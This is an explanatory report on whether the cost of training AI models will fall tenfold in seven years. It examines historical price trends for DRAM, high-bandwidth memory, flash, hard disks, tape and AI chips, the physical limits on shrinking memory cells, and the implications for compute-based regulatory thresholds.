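# Falling hardware prices and the prospect of a tenfold drop in the cost of training AI models

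## What would make training costs fall tenfold in seven years?

Training turns a blank AI model into a working one by running an enormous calculation on specialised computers. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the computing cost of one leading training run at about $500 million. Computer hardware has a long record of getting cheaper. According to the research group AI Impacts (2015), the price of storing a gigabyte fell tenfold about every 4.6 years between 1955 and 2015, and the price of working memory fell at a similar rate until about 2010.

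Memory and storage become ten times cheaper in about seven years, and developers train language models (the kind that write text) on computers full of both. People often extrapolate from this that training should also become ten times cheaper in about seven years.

For memory and storage, seven years is a rule of thumb, slower than the old pace but much faster than the recent one. Bergal (2020) calculated that, at the rate since 2010, the price of DRAM, the fast working memory of computers, would take 14 or 18.5 years to fall tenfold, depending on the dataset. For processors, researchers have measured a seven-year figure. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found that the computation a dollar buys on the chips used for AI rose tenfold every seven years, with a range of five to nine. That is close to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip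 doubles about every two years, or rises tenfold in 6.6 years. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) connects processors to training in a single line, noting that the cost of training AI systems has decreased as this measure has improved. Extrapolating from memory therefore means using memory prices as a stand-in for processor prices, and processor prices as a stand-in for the total cost of training.

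### What a training run does with its hardware

A language model is a very long list of numbers called parameters. They start out random, so the model produces gibberish. During training, computers run the model on a batch of text to predict each next fragment of a word, measure the error, and calculate the small change to each parameter that would have reduced it. They make those changes and go on to the next batch. This main stage, called pre-training, covers billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to Bengio and colleagues. Post-training then refines the model for particular uses, with less computation. Computation is measured in FLOP, and one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The largest training runs have probably used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, a one followed by 26 zeros.

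AI chips do the arithmetic. They are any processors that developers build or use to train and run AI models, such as Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units, originally designed for drawing images) and Google's TPUs (tensor processing units). High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of DRAM layers so close to the processor that it can deliver several terabytes of data a second. It holds the model's parameters during the calculation. Ordinary DRAM, in the server's main memory, is further away and holds the program and the data needed next. Both lose their contents when the power is off, so developers keep the training text and saved copies of the partly trained model on flash, the chip-based storage in solid-state drives. Hard disks, which record data magnetically on spinning platters, are slower and cheaper still, and suit raw archives that don't need to be read quickly.

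According to Epoch AI, a model that does not fit in the chips' own memory runs much more slowly, because the system has to fetch data from main memory or even a hard disk. Developers avoid this by spreading the model over many chips. In *Fermi Estimation for Neural Networks*, Liu considers a hypothetical model with a trillion parameters. At two bytes each, the parameters take up two terabytes, which fills 50 chips with 40 gigabytes of memory each. The usual training method also stores three more numbers for every parameter, which determine the direction and size of its updates, and this raises the total to 200 chips.

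Training does use a lot of memory, so the extrapolation has some basis. But the memory a run can't do without is HBM, which comes as part of the AI chip, so cheaper hard disks would do little to reduce the cost of training.

### The arithmetic of a tenfold fall

Tenfold time is the number of years a price needs to fall to a tenth at a steady rate. If a price drops by a fraction *d* each year, a share (1 − *d*)^*t* of it remains after *t* years. Setting that share to one tenth and solving for *t* gives:

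tenfold time = 1 / (−log₁₀(1 − *d*))

For a yearly fall of 28%, log₁₀(0.72) is −0.143, and 1/0.143 is seven years. The same calculation for other rates:

| Tenfold time | Yearly fall in price | Time for the price to halve | Yearly gain in performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 54% | 0.9 years | 115% |
| 5 years | 37% | 1.5 years | 58% |
| 7 years | 28% | 2.1 years | 39% |
| 10 years | 21% | 3.0 years | 26% |
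| 14 years | 15% | 4.2 years | 18% |

A tenfold drop in seven years requires a fall of about 28% a year. Dividing the 90% drop by seven gives only 13% a year, which would leave the price at 38% of its starting level after seven years, because each cut applies to an already smaller price. Small differences in the yearly rate matter more when the rate is lower. Going from 28% to 21% adds three years to the wait for a tenfold drop, and going from 21% to 15% adds another four.

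Performance per dollar, in the last column, is the computing speed that a dollar spent on chips buys. When a unit of speed becomes 28% cheaper, a dollar buys 1/0.72 = 1.39 times as much of it, a gain of 39%. One analyst may therefore report a 28% fall in price and another a 39% gain in performance per dollar when describing the same trend.

The prices of computer parts fall at very different rates. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026), a cost model for AI-generated content, fits a yearly fall of 30% to the price of AI chip speed and reports a yearly fall of about 9% for hard disks between 2010 and 2022. By the formula, a tenfold drop takes 6.5 years for the chips and 24 years for the disks.

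All of these figures also depend on whether the analyst uses nominal or constant dollars. A nominal price is the amount on the invoice. A price in constant dollars, also called an inflation-adjusted or real price, is that amount converted to the dollars of one chosen date. For its comparison of leading Nvidia hardware, Epoch AI divides each nominal price by a price index at the chip's release and multiplies it by the same index in October 2022. When prices in general are rising, this adjustment raises the price of older hardware relative to newer hardware, so the fall appears faster. Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips sold since 2023 has grown 49% a year in constant 2025 dollars and 45% a year in nominal dollars. At those rates, it would grow tenfold in 5.8 years and 6.2 years, respectively.

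Epoch AI's seven-year figure for AI chips is in constant dollars. With general inflation of 3% a year, a tenfold fall that takes seven years in constant dollars takes about 7.7 years in current dollars, so a developer with a fixed sum of cash should expect to wait somewhat longer than seven years.

### Same run, same ability, largest run

Leaving aside staff and other overheads, the cost of a training run is the number of FLOP it needs divided by the number of FLOP a dollar buys. The seven-year rule concerns only how many FLOP a dollar buys, and people who speak of "the cost of training" make quite different assumptions about how many FLOP a run needs.

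A tenfold fall in training costs may refer to repeating the same run on newer machines. The FLOP count is then fixed, and the cost falls as fast as hardware performance per dollar rises. The extrapolation is most likely to be right under this reading, provided that performance per dollar does rise 39% a year and other costs, including electricity, fall at the same pace. It also assumes steady utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves. Epoch AI gives a range of 20% to 70% for AI training. If a new chip has twice the peak speed for the same money but utilisation falls from 40% to 30%, the developer gets only 1.5 times as much computation per dollar.

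Or they may mean the same ability: any run that produces a model as good as some earlier one. Now the FLOP count falls too, because researchers find training methods that need less computation for the same result, a gain known as algorithmic efficiency. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, write this as two functions, one inside the other:

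*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

An investment of *i* dollars buys *f*ₕ(*i*) operations at the hardware prices of the time. The training methods of the time, represented by *f*ₐ, turn those operations into a model with performance *p*. Both functions improve with time, so the savings multiply. For example, GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost at least $4.6 million in rented computing to train. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

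Andrej Karpathy, whose open-source project nanochat trains small language models, reported in a note reproduced by Willison (2026) that GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019 and that a model at least as good now takes three hours and $73. That is a 600-fold fall in seven years, or tenfold every two and a half years. Hardware improving at the rule-of-thumb pace would explain only a tenfold fall over the same period. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and many people have worked on reproducing it cheaply, so the cost of training large models may not fall as fast. Still, if better methods halved the computation needed each year, the bottom of the range that Bengio and colleagues report, the cost of the same ability would fall tenfold in 3.3 years even if hardware prices stayed the same.

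The remaining possibility is a fall in the cost of the year's largest training run, but that cost has been rising. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the computation used to train leading language models is growing fivefold a year and training costs 3.5-fold. The two rates are roughly consistent, since fivefold growth in FLOP divided by a 1.49-fold gain in performance per dollar is about 3.4. At 3.5-fold a year, the cost rises tenfold in less than two years. For it to fall tenfold in seven years while computation kept growing at that pace, performance per dollar would have to increase nearly sevenfold every year, far faster than at any time in the history of computing, so in practice the cost will fall only if developers stop making the largest run larger.

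*The Cost of Training NLP Models* (Sharir, Peleg and Shoham, 2020) already noted that the cost of an operation was falling while overall training costs climbed into the millions. It also distinguishes the cost of a single run from that of a whole project, a distinction that applies to all three meanings. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, it gives $80,000 for one run and up to $1.6 million once developers had tried different settings and repeated their runs. The choice of what to include can therefore change the figure twentyfold, more than the tenfold fall under discussion.

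### Who can train, and what a FLOP threshold covers

In 2020 Sharir and colleagues thought that few companies, especially startups, could afford a project of about $10 million. As efficiency improves, a given level of performance comes within reach of smaller budgets, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. They also describe a performance effect, in which the same improvements let every budget buy a better model than before. The richest developers benefit from this too, so they tend to stay ahead even while others reproduce their older work. A tenfold fall in training costs would therefore widen access to older models, but would not by itself let a newcomer catch up.

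Regulation is the other reason to distinguish the three meanings, because some rules apply to models based on how much computation went into them. As *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) explains, the EU AI Act places requirements on general-purpose models with systemic risk, which include those trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. This threshold is fixed, so more developers cross it each year as hardware prices fall and budgets grow. Kumar and Manning expect between 103 and 306 models above it by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes from a similar forecast that regulators will have to cope with a large number of qualifying models or raise the threshold over time.

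More efficient algorithms, by contrast, are a reason to lower the threshold. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that governments must do so if developers can train a dangerous model with less computation than the threshold, and cites estimates that the computation needed for a given ability shrinks between threefold and sixtyfold a year. No single threshold can both keep the number of regulated models manageable and continue to cover a given level of ability for long. This is a good argument for the advice in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that regulators update such thresholds and combine them with other measures.

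Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called this bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on verifying computation, since smaller, unmonitored clusters might soon be enough to train a dangerous model. Another user replied that Anthropic's strongest models could have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" of the models.

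## How fast have memory and storage prices fallen?

Most long charts of memory and disk prices draw on data collected by John McCallum, a retired professor of computer science. His list of memory prices starts in 1957 and his list of disk prices in 1956, and he kept both going into the 2020s. According to his note in Our World in Data's *Historical price of disk drives* (2024), he generally recorded the cheapest disk drives he could find at the time. He made an exception for floppy disk drives, which cost more per gigabyte but were cheap enough per unit for ordinary people to buy.

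The memory list, as reproduced in Our World in Data's *Historical price of memory* (2024), has prices for only five of the years before 1973, but for every year from then on. The earliest prices can't be for DRAM, which was invented in 1968 and first sold in 1970, according to Flamm's *Measuring Moore's Law* (2021). They are for older technologies such as core memory, which held each bit in a tiny magnetic ring. A chart of "DRAM prices since 1957" therefore shows prices for other kinds of memory for more than its first decade.

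AI Impacts' *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte*, by Bergal, converts McCallum's memory prices up to 2018 into 2020 dollars. It compares them with a second series, for 1991 to 2019, which Bergal read off a graph by the market research firm Objective Analysis. The two series are close, but this is weak confirmation because AI Impacts did not know the source of the firm's numbers and thought it might be McCallum himself.

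Stanford's *Memory Prices*, a dataset that David Shim maintains, continues McCallum's lists to 2026. From mid-2024 it tracks the cheapest new consumer memory module and hard disk each month, using Keepa, a record of Amazon's retail prices. Shim leaves out floppies, refurbished disks and drives made for data centres. Flash has no comparable long record. McCallum tracked the cheapest USB sticks from 2003 to 2017. He explains in Our World in Data's *Historical price of flash memory* (2024) that he stopped because solid-state drives had become the better guide to flash prices. Stanford's flash series follows consumer solid-state drives from 2016 and has only four approximate points for 2010 to 2016.

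### DRAM

From 1957 to 2018, McCallum's memory prices fell 36% a year after inflation, or tenfold every 5.1 years. In the Objective Analysis series, they fell 33% a year, or tenfold every 5.8 years. From 2010 onwards, the yearly fall was only 15% in McCallum's data and 12% in the other series, rates at which a tenfold drop takes 14 and 18.5 years. After eight years of falling 15% a year, a price is at 27% of its starting level, compared with 3% if it falls 36% a year. A gigabyte of memory therefore cost nearly ten times as much in 2018 as it would have if prices had kept falling 36% a year after 2010.

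The old pace was an average of very uneven periods. Flamm, an economist, tracks DRAM prices from 1974 with a matched-model index, which averages the quarterly price changes of individual chips and links those averages over time. A new chip affects the index only once it has two quarterly prices to compare. On this index, DRAM prices fell 46% a year in the late 1970s and 43% a year in the early 1980s. They fell 25% a year from 1985 to 1990 and 17% a year from 1990 to 1995, when trade disputes between the United States, Europe and the Asian memory makers disturbed world prices. From 1995 to the end of 1999, they again fell 46% a year.

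From 1985 to 1995, DRAM prices took almost ten years to fall tenfold. Over the next five years, they fell nearly twentyfold. A slow decade has therefore been followed by a rapid fall before, although the slowdown after 2010 has more to do with physical limits on shrinking the chips than with trade policy.

For later years, Flamm uses indexes from the Bank of Korea, the central bank of South Korea, where most of the world's DRAM is made. One of them tracks the contract price, which memory makers negotiate with large buyers. This price fell 38% a year from 2005 to 2011, then rose 2% a year from the end of 2011 to the end of 2016. The change is much sharper than the one in the retail data, partly because AI Impacts counts from 2010 and so includes almost two years that Flamm assigns to the period of fast decline.

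More recently, standard memory became cheaper again. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) reports that the price per gigabyte of DDR4, a common generation of DRAM, fell 46% from 2022 to 2025. That is 19% a year, or tenfold in about 11 years. Prices have since risen sharply. TechSpot cites a J.P. Morgan estimate that memory prices have risen more than 400% since the start of 2024. A fivefold rise cancels about ten years of decline at 15% a year, so a trend line that ends in 2026 looks very different from one that ends in 2024.

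### Hard disks, flash and tape

AI Impacts' *Costs of information storage* (2015) estimates from two charts that storage prices fell tenfold every 4.6 years. One chart shows the price of hard disk space falling by six and a half orders of magnitude in the thirty years to 2015. The other shows the price of storage in various formats falling by thirteen orders of magnitude in sixty years. The two rates agree, but the charts overlap, so they are not independent evidence. Both also flatten towards the end. It found that prices had not dropped substantially since 2011 and that a gigabyte of cheap storage still cost about three cents in 2015.

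This stagnation was partly temporary. Backblaze's *Hard Drive Cost Per Gigabyte*, which draws on the online storage company's purchase records, attributes it to a crisis in Thailand's disk industry that began in the second half of 2011 and affected the market into 2013. Prices then started falling again, though slowly. The cheapest disk on McCallum's list cost $31.70 per terabyte (a thousand gigabytes) in May 2015, and *To Store or To Regenerate?* takes a figure of $14.40 for 2022 from the same list. The 24-year tenfold time for hard disks is based on the fall from the list's 2010 price of $46 to that 2022 figure.

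Backblaze, whose records cover roughly 265,000 disks, paid 11.4 cents per gigabyte in 2009 and 1.44 cents in November 2022. That is a fall of 14% a year, and at that rate prices take about 15 years to fall tenfold. Backblaze puts the decline at 0.52% a month, but it gets this by dividing the total percentage drop by the number of months. The compound rate is about 1.2% a month. Compounding the published figure would give 37 years for a tenfold fall instead of 15.

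Backblaze's final price, $14.40 per terabyte, is the same as McCallum's for 2022. Their estimates of the time for a tenfold fall, 15 years and 24, differ entirely because of where the two records start. Backblaze paid $114 per terabyte in 2009, while McCallum found a disk at $46 a year later. Backblaze also predicted that the street price would be stable at one cent per gigabyte by mid-2025, but disks still averaged about 1.5 cents per gigabyte that year, or $15 per terabyte.

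That average comes from *Data Storage Trends*, in which the IBM researchers Lauhoff and Shahidi (2026) divide the industry's total revenue by the number of bits it shipped. By this measure, hard disks became 13% cheaper a year between 2012 and 2025, and flash 17% cheaper. At these rates, a tenfold price drop takes about 17 years for disk and 12 for flash. Flash prices have fallen faster than those of the other storage media since 2012, but at $66 to $70 per terabyte, flash still costs more than four times as much as disk.

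Prices fell more slowly in 2025, the last year in the record, than they had on average. *Data Storage Trends* (Lauhoff and Shahidi, 2025) put 2024 prices at $75 per terabyte for flash and $16 for disks. From those prices, disks fell about 6% in 2025 and flash fell somewhere between 7% and 12%. The yearly rates of decline since 2012 each dropped by one percentage point between the two editions.

Magnetic tape is the cheapest medium, and operators of large archives use it for data they rarely read. Almost all of the price data concern LTO, a standard cartridge format whose makers bring out a larger generation every few years. *To Store or To Regenerate?* lists the price of a single cartridge near the release of each generation:

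| Generation | Date of price | Price per terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| LTO-6 | January 2013 | $46.90 |
| LTO-7 | December 2015 | $31.10 |
| LTO-8 | December 2017 | $15.70 |
| LTO-9 | September 2021 | $11.30 |
| LTO-10 | June 2025 | $10.40 |

From LTO-6 to LTO-9, the price fell about 15% a year, somewhat faster than the paper's figure of "roughly 12%" for the early generations. From LTO-9 to LTO-10, it fell only 2% a year, and at that rate a tenfold drop would take about a century.

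Lauhoff and Shahidi put tape at only $2 per terabyte in 2025, a fifth of the LTO-10 launch price, and find a steady fall of 14% a year since 2012. Their price is lower mostly because they count a cartridge's capacity after compression, which manufacturers conventionally assume makes it 2.5 times larger, and because they use the cheapest cartridge on sale, which in 2025 was an LTO-9. Without compression, their price is $5 per terabyte. The rest of the gap arises because new LTO-10 cartridges cost about twice as much per terabyte as the cheapest LTO-9 cartridges. Prices kept falling for buyers who were content with the older generation, but those who bought each new generation at launch saw almost no improvement after 2021.

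### Where seven years falls

The table below brings the main series together. The tenfold times follow from the yearly rates, except where AI Impacts gives its own.

| Product and kind of price | Source | Period | Yearly change | Tenfold time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, cheapest listing | AI Impacts | 1957–2018 | −36% | 5.1 years |
| DRAM, Objective Analysis series | AI Impacts | 1991–2019 | −33% | 5.8 years |
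| DRAM, cheapest listing | AI Impacts | 2010–2018 | −15% | 14 years |
| DRAM, Objective Analysis series | AI Impacts | 2010–2019 | −12% | 18.5 years |
| DRAM, contract price | Flamm | 2005–2011 | −38% | 4.8 years |
| DRAM, contract price | Flamm | 2011–2016 | +2% | none |
| DDR4 memory | Ma and Patterson | 2022–2025 | −19% | 11 years |
| Storage, various formats | AI Impacts | 1955–2015 | −39% | 4.6 years |
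| Hard disks, consumer retail | *To Store or To Regenerate?* | 2010–2022 | −9% | 24 years |
| Hard disks, bulk purchases | Backblaze | 2009–2022 | −14% | 15 years |
| Hard disks, industry average | Lauhoff and Shahidi | 2012–2025 | −13% | 17 years |
| Flash, industry average | Lauhoff and Shahidi | 2012–2025 | −17% | 12 years |
| Tape, cheapest cartridge | Lauhoff and Shahidi | 2012–2025 | −14% | 15 years |
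| Tape, launch price | *To Store or To Regenerate?* | 2013–2025 | −11% | 19 years |

No row in the table shows prices falling tenfold every seven years. The long-run series show a tenfold fall every 4.6 to 5.8 years, and every series that starts in 2009 or later shows one every 11 years or more. An analyst can still get seven years by choosing a period that includes years before and after the slowdown. Suppose that DRAM became ten times cheaper every five years until 2010 and every 14 years after that. A trend from 2000 to 2018 then covers ten years at the old pace and eight at the new one, and its average tenfold time is seven years. Starting the trend in 1990 gives about six years, and starting it in 2005 gives just over eight. For consumer hard disks, which slowed more, a trend ending in 2022 would have to start around 1994 to give seven years.

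For a time in the 2000s, DRAM and flash prices each fell at a rate of roughly tenfold every seven years, but neither kept up that rate. The Korean contract price of DRAM fell 29% a year between the end of 1999 and the start of 2005, equivalent to a tenfold drop in 6.7 years. The contract price of flash fell 27% a year from 2005 to 2011, equivalent to a tenfold drop in 7.3 years.

A forecast depends heavily on the period it is based on. Memory that costs $100 today would cost $4 in seven years at the pace since 1957, $10 under the seven-year rule, and $32 at the pace from 2010 to 2018. Storage that costs $100 today would cost $51 in seven years at the recent pace of consumer hard disks. The newer rates are the better guide because the slowdown appears in DRAM, disks, flash and tape, and in retail, contract and average prices. But they come from short periods, and the history of DRAM before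 and after 1995 is a reason not to assume that a tenfold drop in memory prices will always take 14 years.

### What distorts a price series

McCallum and Stanford track the lowest listed price, which Stanford's notes distinguish from a contract price, an average price or a confirmed sale. A single seller clearing old stock can move such a series. Searching more listings also tends to produce a lower minimum, even if no seller has changed a price. Stanford's data file gives the number of listings behind each recent monthly figure, so users can check for this.

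The cheapest product may also be a worse one. Some hard disks use shingled recording, which overlaps the data tracks like roof tiles to fit more on a platter. These disks sometimes cost less, but they rewrite data slowly, and Backblaze does not buy them.

Industry averages have a different weakness, because they change with what people buy. If customers switch from small disks to large ones, which cost less per terabyte, the average falls even if the price of every model stays the same. If the average hard disk cost $15 per terabyte in 2025 after falling 13% a year, it cost about $90 in 2012, twice as much as McCallum's cheapest disk in 2010. By 2025 the average was close to his cheapest price for 2022. Some of the 13% annual fall is therefore probably due to a shift towards larger disks, and some to the recovery from the Thai crisis, which was still keeping prices high in 2012.

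Contract prices matter most for AI developers, who buy in bulk. For disks, they differ little from retail prices. Backblaze estimates that guaranteed prices and delivery dates may add a dollar or two per drive, and one of its 16-terabyte drives cost about $230 in 2022. Contract prices for memory are harder to track, and even official statistics on them disagree. Between 2011 and 2016, the Bank of Korea's export price index for flash fell 13% a year, while its producer price index for flash, converted to dollars, fell 6% a year. At those rates, a tenfold fall would take 17 and 39 years, respectively. Flamm notes that the bank has not documented these indexes well, and believes that it updates the weights of the different products only every five years.

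Inflation matters more to these estimates when prices fall slowly. AI Impacts' DRAM rates are in constant dollars. With general inflation of 2% a year, a price that falls 36% a year in constant dollars takes 5.2 years to drop tenfold in constant dollars and 5.4 years in nominal dollars. For a price that falls 15% a year, the times are 14 and 16 years. The 24-year figure for consumer hard disks comes from unadjusted prices, and at the same inflation rate it would be about 20 years in constant dollars. Comparing the DRAM and disk figures directly therefore makes disk prices seem to fall more slowly, relative to DRAM, than they do.

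Price per gigabyte also does not capture changes in a product other than capacity. Newer memory usually delivers data faster, and buyers pay for that speed as well as for capacity. In the DDR4 figures that Ma and Patterson report, the price per unit of bandwidth (the amount of data the memory can deliver per second) fell to 0.45 times its 2022 level, a larger drop than in the price per gigabyte. Charts of price per gigabyte therefore understate how much prices have fallen for buyers who need speed.

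High-bandwidth memory (HBM) has become more expensive, while ordinary DDR4 became cheaper over the same years. Ma and Patterson find that both a gigabyte of HBM and a given amount of HBM bandwidth cost 1.35 times as much in 2025 as in 2023, because taller stacks and denser chips are harder to manufacture. The HBM figures are less certain than those for other memory, because manufacturers sell HBM only to makers of AI chips under confidential contracts, and Stanford's HBM prices are sparse estimates by industry analysts. McCallum's long record of falling prices covers ordinary computer memory, whereas HBM, which training runs need, was getting more expensive even before the general price rise.

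## Why did memory and storage get cheaper, and why did the fall slow?

Manufacturers made memory and storage cheaper mainly by fitting more bits into the same area of silicon or magnetic disk. Around 2010 this became much harder for DRAM and for hard disks, for different physical reasons, and prices began to fall more slowly. Flash makers had a similar problem a few years later and got round it by stacking memory cells in layers.

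### More bits per wafer

A chip maker starts with a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and finally cuts it into hundreds of chips, or dies. In between, machines coat the wafer with a material, project a pattern onto it with light and etch the pattern into the surface, again and again. Most of these steps cost the same however many memory cells the pattern contains. In IMF slides on the economics of the industry, the cost of a bit is the product of two factors:

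cost per bit = (processing cost / area of working silicon) × (area of silicon / bit)

When more chips fail their tests, each square millimetre of working silicon costs more. Shrinking the memory cells reduces the area each bit needs. According to a 2004 report by JEITA, a Japanese electronics industry association, each new generation of manufacturing technology makes the smallest features 30% narrower. A cell that is 30% smaller in both directions takes up about half the area (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), so a wafer holds about twice as many bits. Finer patterns need better machines and more steps, which makes each wafer more expensive to process, but the cost per bit still falls if the cost of processing a wafer less than doubles.

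The following table uses invented round numbers:

| Generation | Cost of a wafer | Gigabytes per wafer | Cost per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | $4,000 | 10,000 | $0.40 |
| New, features 30% narrower | $4,800 | 20,000 | $0.24 |
| New, features 8% narrower | $4,800 | 11,800 | $0.41 |

The 30% shrink cuts the cost of a gigabyte by 40%. If makers repeated it every 18 months, the cost would fall 29% a year, or tenfold in just under seven years. Flamm finds that the manufacturing cost of transistors fell at a similar rate, 20% to 30% a year, while regular shrinking lasted. DRAM makers also saved silicon by simplifying the cell, which helps explain why memory prices fell faster than transistor costs. Early DRAM used three transistors per bit, and by 1977 the leading design used one transistor and one capacitor, as Patel, Koch and Tanj (2024) recount in *The Memory Wall*, an analysis for the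 research firm SemiAnalysis.

With an 8% shrink, the same rise in processing cost makes a gigabyte slightly more expensive than in the previous generation. DRAM makers have come close to this point. According to Choe's *DRAM Scaling Trend and Beyond*, Micron for many years shrank the smallest dimensions of its DRAM cells by 15% to 25% each generation. In the generation that the industry calls 1z, all three of the largest makers shrank them by about 8% or less.

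### The DRAM capacitor

The capacitor is the main reason DRAM is hard to shrink. It stores a one or a zero as the presence or absence of a small electric charge. The cell's transistor is a switch between the capacitor and a long wire, the bitline, which many cells share. To read a cell, the chip turns the switch on, the charge spreads along the bitline, and a circuit called a sense amplifier detects the slight change in voltage.

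According to *The Memory Wall*, a full capacitor holds only about 40,000 electrons and has a capacitance (the charge it holds per volt) of 6 to 7 femtofarads. The bitline, the wire that connects it to the amplifier, can have a capacitance of more than 30 femtofarads, so the signal is several times weaker by the time it reaches the amplifier. The charge also leaks away, and the chip has to read and rewrite every cell as often as every 32 milliseconds. If a capacitor is too small, its signal is lost in noise or its charge leaks away before the next rewrite.

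Capacitance depends on the area of the capacitor's surfaces and the thickness of the insulation between them. Makers have preserved the area by building taller capacitors, which are now about 1,000 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) tall and only tens of nanometres wide, a ratio close to 100 to 1. *Architectural Techniques to Enable Reliable and Scalable Memory Systems* (2017) calculates that when a cell's area halves, its capacitor has to become twice as deep to hold the same charge. For a simple cylinder, 40% more depth would be enough, but the ratio of depth to width would still double. Makers then have to etch billions of straight, extremely narrow holes and line each with even layers a few nanometres thick. In *The Future of Memory*, Dayo, Liu and colleagues (2025) conclude that this etching and the complicated transistors that limit leakage keep newer generations of DRAM cells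 from getting cheaper as they shrink, much as in the last row of the table.

Makers have also accepted less charge in each cell. The 2017 work puts the capacitance a cell needs at about 25 femtofarads, whereas Choe reports less than 10 for the 1z generation and the one after it. *System-Technology Co-Optimization of Bitline Routing and Bonding Pathways in Monolithic 3D DRAM* (2026) uses an estimate of 4 femtofarads for a more recent generation. Better amplifiers and insulating materials have made this possible, but the amplifiers have to shrink too, and smaller ones are less sensitive.

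Cells that are closer together also disturb one another. If a program opens one row of cells often enough, bits in neighbouring rows can flip, a fault known as RowHammer. In *Rethinking the Producer-Consumer Relationship in Modern DRAM-Based Systems*, Patel, Shahroodi and colleagues (2024) cite tests in which flipping bits took 69,200 openings in chips from 2010 to 2013 and only 4,800 in chips from 2019 and 2020. Keeping such small cells reliable adds costs that offset part of the saving from shrinking them.

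### How much die capacity has slowed

The first 8-gigabit (one-gigabyte) DRAM dies appeared in 2014. Ma and Patterson report that a fourfold increase from there will take more than ten years, while earlier fourfold increases took three to six. Annual growth in capacity per die has thus slowed from 26–59% to less than 15%. If the cost of making a die stayed constant, 15% growth would lower the cost per bit by 13% a year, close to the 12–15% annual fall in retail DRAM prices in the years after 2010.

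The match may be partly luck, because a maker can also raise a die's capacity by making the die larger, which doesn't reduce the silicon used per bit. *The Memory Wall* instead measures density, in bits per unit of area, and finds that it only doubled in the decade to 2024, a rise of 7% a year. When density was growing fastest, it doubled every 18 months.

The survey of 58 datasheets from 19 manufacturers by Patel, Shahroodi and colleagues shows a milder slowdown, with growth in capacity per chip falling from about 41% a year in 1970–2000 to 32% a year in 2000–2020. But they date the marked slowdown to 2010, so the 32% figure averages a decade of faster growth with a decade of slower growth.

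DRAM makers can still make one large saving by changing the layout of the memory cell. Engineers measure a cell's area in multiples of F², where F is the width of the smallest feature. The standard cell has taken up 6F² since 2007. The Component Club's *Samsung Breaks the 10nm DRAM Barrier* (2026) describes a new Samsung design with a cell of 4F², which is 30% to 50% denser. Makers can do this only once, since 4F² is the theoretical minimum for a single layer of cells. The design also requires an upright transistor, which is harder to manufacture. Even if wafers cost no more to process, fitting 50% more bits on each one would make each bit 33% cheaper, about as much as prices used to fall in a single year.

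### How flash makers escaped

A flash cell is a transistor with no capacitor. It has a thin layer that traps electrons, and the trapped charge changes the voltage at which the transistor switches on. Flash makers used to shrink this cell almost every year. Samsung went from features of 120 nanometres in 2003 to 16 in 2014, according to *3D NAND* (Jones, 2016). By then, creating such fine patterns accounted for nearly two-thirds of the cost of processing a wafer, each cell held fewer electrons, and neighbouring cells interfered with each other.

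In 2014 Samsung began selling flash memory with vertical rows of cells. The manufacturer deposits alternating layers of two materials, etches holes through the whole stack, and lines each hole with a charge-trapping layer and a channel for the current. A cell forms wherever a hole crosses a layer that will carry a control wire, so a single pattern of holes creates cells in all of those layers at once. The holes can be much wider than the finest features of flat flash. The manufacturer cuts the edge of the stack into a staircase so that a wire can reach each layer.

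Flat flash had reached 1.1 gigabits per square millimetre at 16 nanometres. Samsung's 48-layer flash reached 2.62 in 2016, even though its cells were larger. Jones estimated that Micron's 32-layer flash cost 25% less per bit than its best flat flash, after allowing for the larger number of faulty chips. Some analysts thought that stacking would not break even until 48 layers.

Stacking has diminishing returns, because every extra layer needs more material and deeper etching. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a wafer costs $3,000 plus $10 for each layer. Going from 100 layers to 200 lowers the cost per layer from $40 to $25, and going to 400 lowers it to $17.50, but it can never fall below $10. In real stacks the cost per layer falls more slowly than this, because each layer gets harder to process as the stack gets taller. SemiWiki reports that a single deep etch can take 30 to 60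 minutes per wafer. A 1,000-layer stack would be about 30 micrometres thick, and imec's *NAND flash, industry's primary storage technology* explains that keeping the etched holes equally wide all the way down raises the cost.

Blocks and Files' *Kioxia plots tech route to 1,000 layer 3D NAND by 2027* reports that the number of layers in flash memory rose from 24 in 2014 to 238 in 2022, or by a third each year. At that rate, flash would have about 745 layers in 2026, but TechInsights' *Memory Technology Roadmaps* lists products with 276 and 286 layers and a planned one with 332. Jacobs, in *Samsung reveals next-gen memory with stacked HBM and 400-layer NAND*, reports that Samsung has presented a design with more than 400. The research institute imec now expects 1,000 layers around 2030, three years later than the Japanese flash maker Kioxia had thought possible.

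Makers have made up some of the difference by storing more bits in each cell and packing the cells more tightly. Ma and Patterson find that flash capacity still doubles every three years. If processing costs stayed flat, that would make flash 21% cheaper each year, but it has actually become 17% cheaper a year on average since 2012.

DRAM makers hope to stack cells too, but each cell would still need its capacitor. In the 2026 study that assumes a capacitance of 4 femtofarads, reaching 2.6 gigabits per square millimetre takes 87 or 137 layers, depending on the transistor material. The staircase is also a bigger problem than in flash, where thousands of cells share each layer's wire and the area of its step. *First Demonstration of Flip DRAM from Process, Architecture to System* (2026) explains that DRAM has to be fast, so each wire serves far fewer cells and the staircase takes up more area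 per cell. Dayo and colleagues describe the cost of stacked DRAM as unknown, and a seven-year price forecast made today should not rely on stacking.

### Recording density on hard disks

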